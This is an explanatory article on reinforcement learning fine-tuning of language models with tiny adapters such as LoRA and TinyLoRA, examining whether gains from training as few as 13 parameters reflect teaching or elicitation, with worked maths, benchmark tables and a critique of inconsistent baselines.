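# Reinforcement learning with very few trained parameters: does it teach a language model or only elicit what it can already do?

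## What are reinforcement learning fine-tuning and parameter-efficient training?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already produce text. The model answers many practice questions, a scoring procedure rates the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Engineers adopted this method to improve models at tasks such as mathematics and programming. To save memory and money, they also adopted parameter-efficient training, which adjusts a model by training very few numbers, called parameters. These are usually a small added set, and the original parameters stay unchanged. The two methods work well together. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised an openly available model's score on a school mathematics test from 76% to 91% by training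 13 parameters. Understanding why this is surprising requires knowing what a model's parameters do and how a score can change them.

### Weights, tokens and sampling

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the 13-number experiment, has about 7.6 billion of them. Most are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The model turns its input into lists of several thousand numbers and multiplies these lists by one matrix after another, with some simpler operations in between.

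A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this random process, called sampling, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, while higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

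Small changes in token probabilities can produce a large change in accuracy. Suppose a solution has ten points where a wrong token would ruin it, and the model picks a right token at each with probability 0.9. The whole solution is then correct about 35% of the time. If the probability at each point rises to 0.98, the solution is correct about 82% of the time.

### Three kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A training algorithm runs through trillions of tokens and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then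 continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains such a model to answer questions, producing an instruction-tuned model. The training data consists of questions paired with finished answers, and training raises the probability of each answer token by token, as in pretraining. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which a second model, trained on human comparisons of answers, scores the first model's answers.

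In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a fixed program checks them, so training requires neither worked solutions for the model to imitate nor human comparisons. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024). In mathematics, the program typically compares the final result with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the model trains only on text it produced itself, researchers dispute whether RLVR can give it anything it did not already have.

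RLVR usually follows SFT, but it doesn't have to. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct results and for keeping to a format. In the 13-number experiment, the base model was already instruction-tuned. This difference affects any claim about what reinforcement learning added, because a pretrained-only model can improve a good deal merely by learning to answer instead of rambling.

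### The policy gradient

In pretraining and SFT, the target text determines how to adjust the model's billions of weights. In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model's output is only scored 1 or 0. That score has no usable gradient with respect to the weights, so training needs another way to work out how to change them.

Using the average reward avoids this problem. For a given question, the average reward is the sum, over every answer the model could give, of the answer's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, and each probability has a slope with respect to each weight. One could multiply each answer's slopes by its reward and add the results across all answers, which would give one number per weight. This list of numbers is the gradient, and a small step along it raises the average reward.

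The number of possible answers is astronomical, so nobody can compute that sum. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. With this substitution each answer enters the sum in proportion to its own probability, and a sum of that kind is an average over sampled answers. A handful of samples gives a rough but usable estimate. The logarithm also splits an answer's probability, which is a product over tokens, into a sum with one term per token. The result is the policy gradient ("policy" being the reinforcement learning word for the model that acts):

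$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\,(R(y) - b)\,\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a sampled answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $\pi$ is the model's probability. The term inside the sum is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely at that position. The factor in front sets how far the weights move, and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

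The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward on this question. Subtracting it means that an answer counts as good or bad relative to what the model normally achieves on the question. This does not change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so a push applied equally to all of them cancels out. However, it greatly reduces the noise. Lambert explains that estimates from a few samples vary widely, especially when every reward is either zero or one.

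SFT fits the same formula. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses several training methods in this form. For SFT, the factor in front is 1 and the answers come from a dataset. RLVR does the same calculation for each token, but the model generates the answers and the factor can be negative.

### GRPO, step by step

Where should the baseline come from? The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. In *DeepSeekMath* DeepSeek replaced it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from several answers to the same question. One round goes like this:

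1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to a question from the current model, and record the probability of every token at that moment.
2. Score each answer, giving rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation: $\hat{A}_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage.
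4. For each token, form the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of its probability under the model being updated to the probability recorded in step 1.
5. Adjust the weights so as to increase the objective below, then sample new answers from the changed model.

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\Big]$$

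Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the ratio clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The two fractions average over the answers in the group and over the tokens of each answer. At the first update the ratio is 1, and the slope of the main term is the policy gradient with $\hat{A}_i$ as its factor. The clip matters when a trainer takes several steps on one batch of answers. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has shifted by a set amount, commonly 20%. For example, a token that started at probability 0.30 stops contributing to the slope once it rises to 0.36 in a good answer or falls to 0.24 in a bad one. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, usually the model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert notes that many recipes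 for training reasoning omit this term, and Morris and colleagues omitted it in their runs on school mathematics.

DeepSeek's first GRPO run sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. It made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero popularized the now-common practice of pairing GRPO with a simple check of whether the answer is correct.

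### Eight answers, two of them correct

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.

The update therefore raises the probability of every token, at its position, in the two correct answers and lowers it in the six wrong ones at a third of the strength. It treats all tokens within an answer alike, so a clumsy detour in a correct answer becomes more likely and a sound first step in a wrong answer becomes less likely. Many of these changes cancel. If all eight answers begin with the same word and have the same length, that word receives two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which sum to zero. The remaining effect comes from the places where correct and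 wrong answers differ.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update from one question equals the standard deviation in the last column times the difference between two average directions, one favouring the correct answers and the other favouring the wrong ones. This multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split between correct and wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation is a contested choice. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*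 (2025), omits this step to remove a bias that depends on how hard the question is.

If all eight answers are wrong, however close they came, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. The same happens when all eight are right. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight contains no correct answer about two times in three. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that are all right or all wrong at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates. The recipe in *DAPO* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

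Training can still work when many steps give no reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems in which 70% of the steps showed zero reward. The run looked so broken that the decision to stop it had already been written down, but the model was improving steadily on the remaining steps.

RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward works on a question only if the model already answers it correctly some of the time. Such training may still take a model beyond what the base model can do, because success on easier questions changes the weights, and the changed model may then correctly answer a question it had always failed.

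### LoRA and the counting of parameters

Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so the training software must store a gradient and other values for each one. An adapter avoids this by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small set of added parameters.

The best-known adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. For a weight matrix $W$ it uses

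$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W$ is frozen, $\alpha$ is a constant and only $B$ and $A$ are trainable. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added. The number $r$ is the rank. $B$ starts at zero, which means that the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until the first update.

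Fully fine-tuning this one matrix trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA trains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 at rank 1, which is 2,048 times fewer, and 131,072 at rank 16.

At rank 1, $A$ is a single row of numbers, and multiplying it by the matrix's input yields one number that measures how strongly a particular pattern is present. $B$ is a single column, which represents a fixed direction. The adapter can only add that direction to the matrix's output, in proportion to the strength of the pattern. Training this few parameters can still change many weights, because the product $BA$ can be added to $W$ after training. This may change nearly all 16.8 million entries, though not independently of one another.

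Earlier work had found that large pretrained models can adapt to a task even when training can move them in only a few independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the change to each matrix would also have a low rank. On GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, rank 1 or 2 was enough for the tasks they tried, all of them supervised. Adapting two kinds of matrix at rank 4 shrank the file that stores one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

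A model contains many matrices, so even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). Ordinary LoRA cannot go lower if it covers every matrix, since each needs at least one row and one column. Training only a few dozen or a few hundred parameters requires a different method.

### Benchmarks, models and pass@k

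Three mathematics tests recur in this research. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MATH contains problems from secondary-school competitions, and many evaluations use a 500-problem subset called MATH500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a far harder contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's first GRPO run raised the scores of its instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

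Most of the models come from two families with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They typically have 1 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a Qwen model learns from reinforcement learning alone. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main comparison for this reason.

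Ordinary accuracy, the share of problems that a model solves with one sampled answer, also goes by the name pass@1. The share solved by at least one of $k$ sampled answers is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the usual way to estimate it. Sample $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following over all problems:

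$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With eight answers, two of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate underestimates it on average. In this example the success rate is 0.25, so that method gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68.

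The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the programming model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.005, so a test with one attempt would nearly always record a failure. A hundred attempts at that problem have about a 39% chance of including a solution.

The small updates are hard to interpret because training may make an ability the model already has appear reliably, which is elicitation, or give it an ability it lacked, which is teaching. Thirteen trained parameters take up 26 bytes, less than the text of a single word problem. A method for solving word problems seems unlikely to fit in that space, which suggests that the method was already in the frozen weights. When DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO, they found that training improved their model's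 score when the most common of several answers counted, but did not improve its pass@k. They suspected that training had made correct answers more likely without adding fundamental ability.

A small update limits how much information training can have added to the weights, but its size does not show what the model could do before. A slight change might combine two skills that the base model never used together, which might let the model solve problems that the base model would fail however often it tried. A large gain from a tiny update could therefore come from teaching the model something new or from eliciting what it could already do, and only experiments that test the base model's own abilities can distinguish the two.

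## How few parameters can be trained without losing the gain?

Thinking Machines found no measurable loss in performance when reinforcement learning on mathematics problems trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. Morris and colleagues then built an adapter that can shrink to a single parameter. At that size, it keeps part of the gain. Calculating how much requires the model's score before training, and their paper contains two different figures for that score.

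### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the trained parameters, and the best rate for an adapter differs from the best rate for the full model. If an experimenter uses one rate for both, a poor result may only mean that the rate was wrong. Thinking Machines therefore trained adapters of each rank, and the full model, at many learning rates and compared the best runs.

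The first experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, separately on GSM8K and MATH. They used a basic policy gradient that subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does. The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems, with 32 sampled answers to each. On both datasets, the adapters, down to rank 1, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of training. That noise could have hidden a difference of about a point. The adapters also performed well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

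The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and it barely depended on the rank r because the LoRA formula includes a factor of 1/r. A higher rank adds more terms to the product of the two thin matrices, and dividing by r averages them, so the first update has the same expected size at any rank. Without this factor, the best rate depends on the rank. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the best rate for RLVR fell as the rank rose, consistent with a prediction that it shrinks with the square root of the rank.

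Thinking Machines then moved to DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, and to Qwen3-8B, again starting from the pretrained-only model. With the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves for the different adapter ranks and for full fine-tuning almost coincided. Results were also similar on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, which were not in the training data. With both the small adapters and full fine-tuning, answers grew longer and the models began to backtrack and check their own work.

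In supervised fine-tuning on two large collections of example answers, by contrast, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. Thinking Machines' explanation is that a reward carries far less information than a written answer, so an adapter has less to store in reinforcement learning.

### Repeating the comparison

Engineers at Hugging Face repeated the Thinking Machines comparison on SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained a rank-1 adapter for 500 steps on mathematics problems, and its average reward followed the same curve as full fine-tuning. This test is weaker than the original because it used one learning rate for each method and tracked reward on the training problems, not accuracy on new ones. A second small reproduction, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA can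 match full fine-tuning when data is limited, and LoRA's best learning rate was again around ten times that of full fine-tuning.

The most detailed independent sweep gave a stranger result. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the pretrained-only Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3%. The adapters scored as follows:

| LoRA rank | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
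|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

Rank 1 again did as well as full fine-tuning. Its two-point lead means little, because each rank was run only once, and three full fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed varied by several points. The collapse at rank 128 is far too large to be seed noise, but Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at that rank without a collapse. Kazakov and Javat used a single learning rate and one pass through the data for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which training collapses. Their sweep is good evidence that a large adapter can be harder to train than a small one when both use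 the same training settings, but it doesn't show that extra parameters are harmful in themselves.

They also tried a task outside mathematics, logic puzzles from the Enigmata collection, and there a small adapter did fall short. LoRA at rank 8 solved 11.8% of the evaluation puzzles, while full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. The form of the adapter or the fixed training recipe may explain this gap better than the number of trained parameters. QuanTA, an adapter that builds its update from a chain of small arrays, solved 20.6% with 35 million parameters, less than half a percent of the model, and LoRA's 22 million were not many fewer. The question is still open because the experiment had only one run per method and one kind of puzzle.

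### How TinyLoRA gets below one parameter per matrix

Morris and colleagues took the rows and columns from the model's own weights and trained only how to combine them, which requires fewer trained parameters than rank-1 LoRA.

The starting point is the singular value decomposition, a standard way to rewrite a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the input and adds one direction to the output, with a certain strength. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, keeps the $r$ strongest pieces of each weight matrix and uses

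$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$$

Here $V$ holds the $r$ input patterns, $U$ holds the $r$ output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths. All three come from the frozen matrix $W$ and never change. Only $R$, an $r \times r$ matrix, is trainable. It controls how much each input pattern contributes to each output direction. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix at rank 2, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers and LoRA-XS trains four. LoRA-XS reaches its minimum of one trained number per matrix at rank 1.

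TinyLoRA keeps this formula but builds the grid $R$ as a weighted sum of random grids:

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Each $P_i$ is a grid of random numbers, drawn once and then frozen. Training changes only the $u$ weights $v_1$ to $v_u$. If $u$ is 1, the update to a matrix has a fixed random form, and training can change only its size and sign.

The last step is to share trained numbers across matrices. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total, so TinyLoRA trains 196 parameters when each matrix has its own number. If up to sixteen matrices share each number, TinyLoRA trains 13 parameters (196/16 = 12.25, rounded up). If all the matrices share one number, it trains a single parameter. Matrices that share a number still get different updates, because each has its own $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$.

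The count of 13 is therefore the number of values that training can set independently, not the number of weights that change. The frozen weights and a random number generator fix what each value controls before training starts, and training then has to find good values.

Morris and colleagues tested several design choices on 3-billion-parameter models. Keeping two pieces of each matrix worked a little better than keeping one, but keeping more than two worked worse, so they used two in the main experiments. For a given number of parameters, giving each matrix its own number worked better than having a larger group of matrices share several numbers. When sharing was necessary, it worked better among matrices at a similar depth than among matrices of the same type.

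*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to calculate mathematical guarantees about how a trained model will perform on problems it has not seen. These guarantees are useful only if the update has a very short description, and ordinary LoRA adapters are too large for that.

### What the small updates achieved

Morris and colleagues ran two main experiments with GRPO. In the first, they trained on GSM8K alone, going through its 7,500 problems three times with four sampled answers per problem. In the second, they used 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, with eight answers per problem. For every update size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results for each over three random seeds, and kept the best.

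The well-known result on GSM8K is 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters. Training 120 parameters gave 95%, and training just one raised accuracy by about 4 points. Qwen3-8B did better, scoring 94.7% with 13 parameters and about 82% with one.

In the MATH experiment, Morris and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of problems: GSM8K, MATH500, the 2024 AIME, AMC23 (from the contests that qualify American students for the AIME), OlympiadBench (from mathematical olympiads) and Minerva Math (university-level questions). The table below shows the average scores of two models and the gain recovered, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

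| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average | Gain recovered | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | | 37.2 | |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | | |
| 49 | 49.6 | 62% | | |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 91% | 52.9 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

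The first model's average score suggests that it needs very few trained parameters, but the average hides large differences between the tests. With 13 parameters, GSM8K improved as much as under full fine-tuning, while Minerva Math rose by only 1.4 points out of a possible 12.9. Almost two thirds of the gain in the average came from AMC23 and AIME, which together have only 70 problems. That is too few for a precise percentage, which probably explains why 49 parameters appear to do slightly worse than 13.

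The number of parameters needed varies among 7-billion-parameter models, even within one family. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, training 196 parameters recovered less than a third of the gain, and the MATH500 score fell slightly, from 63.6% to 62.0%. Doubling the number to 392 brought most of the improvement, but even 100,352 parameters recovered only four-fifths of the gain.

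Morris and colleagues also trained the same adapters on GSM8K with SFT. With 13 parameters, SFT reached 83% and reinforcement learning reached 91%. With 120 parameters, they reached 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, and in their experiments it worked best with at least a million parameters. They conclude that a small adapter can hold what a model learns from rewards but not what it learns from written solutions.

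### What did the model score before training?

All these gains depend on the untrained model's score, which the paper reports inconsistently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% on GSM8K in the text but at 88.2% in the main table. Training 13 parameters therefore added either 15 points or fewer than 4. The Kaitchup's commentary on the paper, *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, uses the higher baseline and describes a gain from 88% to about 91%.

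In the main TinyLoRA table, the figures for the untrained model and for full fine-tuning come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied reinforcement learning to ten open models that had only been pretrained. Its results for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training, match the table's rows for "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" on all six tests, so those rows describe a different model from the one in the heading. Either the 13-parameter model also started from the pretrained-only version and the label is wrong, or the table compares a trained instruction-tuned model with an untrained model that had no instruction tuning.

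Zeng and colleagues tested the untrained models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, but tested the trained models by sampling at temperature 1. The two methods can give very different scores for the same model, which further complicates the comparison.

An independent study makes it possible to see how much this matters. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same six sets of problems, with greedy decoding and with sampling. The averages of their scores before any training are:

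| Untrained model | Sampled at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.4 | 51.4 |

With greedy decoding, the pretrained-only model scores almost exactly the 40.3 in the TinyLoRA table. The instruction-tuned model scores about as much before training as the 13-parameter model did after it (50.1). If Morris and colleagues started the MATH experiment from the instruction-tuned version, their 13 parameters may have added almost nothing. If they started from the pretrained-only version, the gain was real and could be larger than the table shows, since a sampled baseline would be lower. The 66% recovery figure is only meaningful in the second case. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and used their own grading software, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful, but the difference between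 40 and 50 is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

The GSM8K experiment has a similar problem. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 90.9% for the untrained instruction-tuned model with sampling and 91.7% with greedy decoding, so the decoding method cannot explain a starting score of 76%. A strict answer check might, because it marks a correct result in the wrong format as an error. The TinyLoRA table also gives 76.0% as the untrained score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which may be relevant. Whatever the cause, a model that can already score about 91% has not learned much if it scores 91% after training. The 95% that Morris and colleagues obtained with 120 parameters is more convincing because it is higher than any of the untrained scores.

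The comparison with SFT also depends on the baseline. SFT with 13 parameters improved the model by 7 points if it started at 76%, but made it worse if it started near 90%. In the second case, the result would not show that 13 parameters are too few to store what SFT teaches, because imitating the dataset's answers may have moved the model away from a better way of solving the problems.

### Training with a handful of parameters again

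Kulkarni and colleagues also repeated the training itself, with ten models and more than 2,000 runs. They simplified the method by letting all the matrices share the same numbers, and they trained the 7-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH problems. Their work is therefore a close but not exact replication of the MATH experiment.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had little room to improve. With 1 to 16 parameters, GRPO changed the sampled GSM8K score by at most 0.4 points and the MATH500 score by at most 0.7. An ordinary LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH500, so the small size of the update was not the main obstacle. Qwen's developer had already used reinforcement learning to improve this model's mathematics.

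The pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B improved, but how much depends heavily on how the improvement is measured. The first row of the table gives the score before training, and the other rows give the change in percentage points after GRPO.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH500, sampled | MATH500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 1 | +4.3 | −0.4 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
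| 4 | +6.9 | −1.3 | +6.9 | +0.8 |
| 16 | +12.7 | +0.5 | +14.3 | +3.7 |
| 256 | +15.6 | +0.2 | +16.9 | +3.1 |

With sampling, a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters added 28.5 points on MATH500. Training only 16 parameters recovered half of that gain, and training 256 recovered 59%. This supports the central claim of Morris and colleagues that a tiny update can produce a good part of the gain from a large one.

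Most of the improvement disappears when the untrained model uses greedy decoding, picking the most probable token each time. Even after training 256 parameters, the sampled scores of about 80% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH500 were below the untrained model's greedy scores. Lowering the temperature could therefore have achieved much of the small updates' gain without training. The large LoRA adapter went further, reaching 72% on MATH500 with sampling, 8 points above the untrained model's greedy score.

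The gains also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, all pretrained only, barely improved with four or fewer trained parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded more like the other Qwen model, gaining 8.5 points on MATH500 with four parameters and 21.7 with 256, compared with 30.4 for the large adapter.

With so few parameters, training can work without the policy gradient. Kulkarni and colleagues mainly tested Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. The program tries one setting of the trained numbers, counts how many of 256 training problems the model solves, fits a statistical model to all the results so far, and uses it to choose the next setting. On the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B, this search added 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points to the sampled MATH500 score with one, two and four parameters, compared with 4.8,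 2.2 and 6.9 for GRPO. The search used about 30% as much computation as GRPO, but on this model it lost its advantage at eight parameters and fell behind at 64 and above.

So a weak GRPO result with two or four parameters doesn't rule out better settings of the same adapter. The search can also improve greedy accuracy directly, which GRPO cannot do because it needs varied answers to compare. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, setting two parameters this way raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 41.5% to about 69%. Part of that improvement came from fixing a fault that made the untrained model repeat itself until it ran out of space.

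## Why does reinforcement learning need so little capacity?

Researchers offer two explanations for why small adapters work much better with reinforcement learning than with SFT. One is that a right-or-wrong reward carries very little information, so the adapter has little to store. The other is that the model trains on its own answers, so training changes it only slightly. Experiments support both explanations, but these explain the success of million-parameter adapters much better than that of 13-parameter adapters.

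### At most one bit per answer

The information in a text, for a given model, is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. A token with probability 1 takes no bits, and an improbable token takes several. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token, so memorising a worked solution of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 bits. In RLVR, only the checker's verdict comes from outside the model, and a verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit.

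In Thinking Machines' MATH experiment, the model gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Each answer supplied at most one bit, so the total was at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, nearly ten per bit. By contrast, 10,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain around 10 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for much longer, with 10,400 steps of 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Those 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

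An inequality makes the argument exact. In the policy gradient, the direction in which an answer moves the weights depends only on the text and the current model, so the checker can influence the update only through the advantage. If $G$ is the update, $R$ is the unknown rule that decides which answers earn a reward, and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, then

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\hat{A})$$

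The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the update provides about the rule, given everything that happened earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to record it. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success probability of $p$, each reward has an entropy of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits if it succeeds a quarter of the time, 0.29 bits at 5% and zero if it never succeeds. GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards for a whole group of answers, so the advantages for a group of eight contain at most eight bits in total.

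This bound depends on the algorithm but not on the size of the model. Thinking Machines warns that the limit of one bit per answer may hold only for policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also trains the model to predict its environment could extract far more information from each attempt.

### How many bits can an adapter store?

Comparing 320,000 bits with 3 million parameters requires knowing how many bits a parameter can store. Thinking Machines relied on an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which came from training whole networks. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapters directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and knowledge of language cannot help compress it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the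 adapter must have stored the other 604. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped growing.

Most of these tests used a model with only 2.2 million parameters, which made very long training practical. The attention layers in the table bring in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layers process each position separately.

| What was trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
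|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and the totals were still rising when training stopped. The older estimate of 2 bits is therefore about right for adapters, at least on small models. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits, which is almost twenty times what the MATH rewards could have supplied but less than the 10 million bits in the imagined set of worked solutions.

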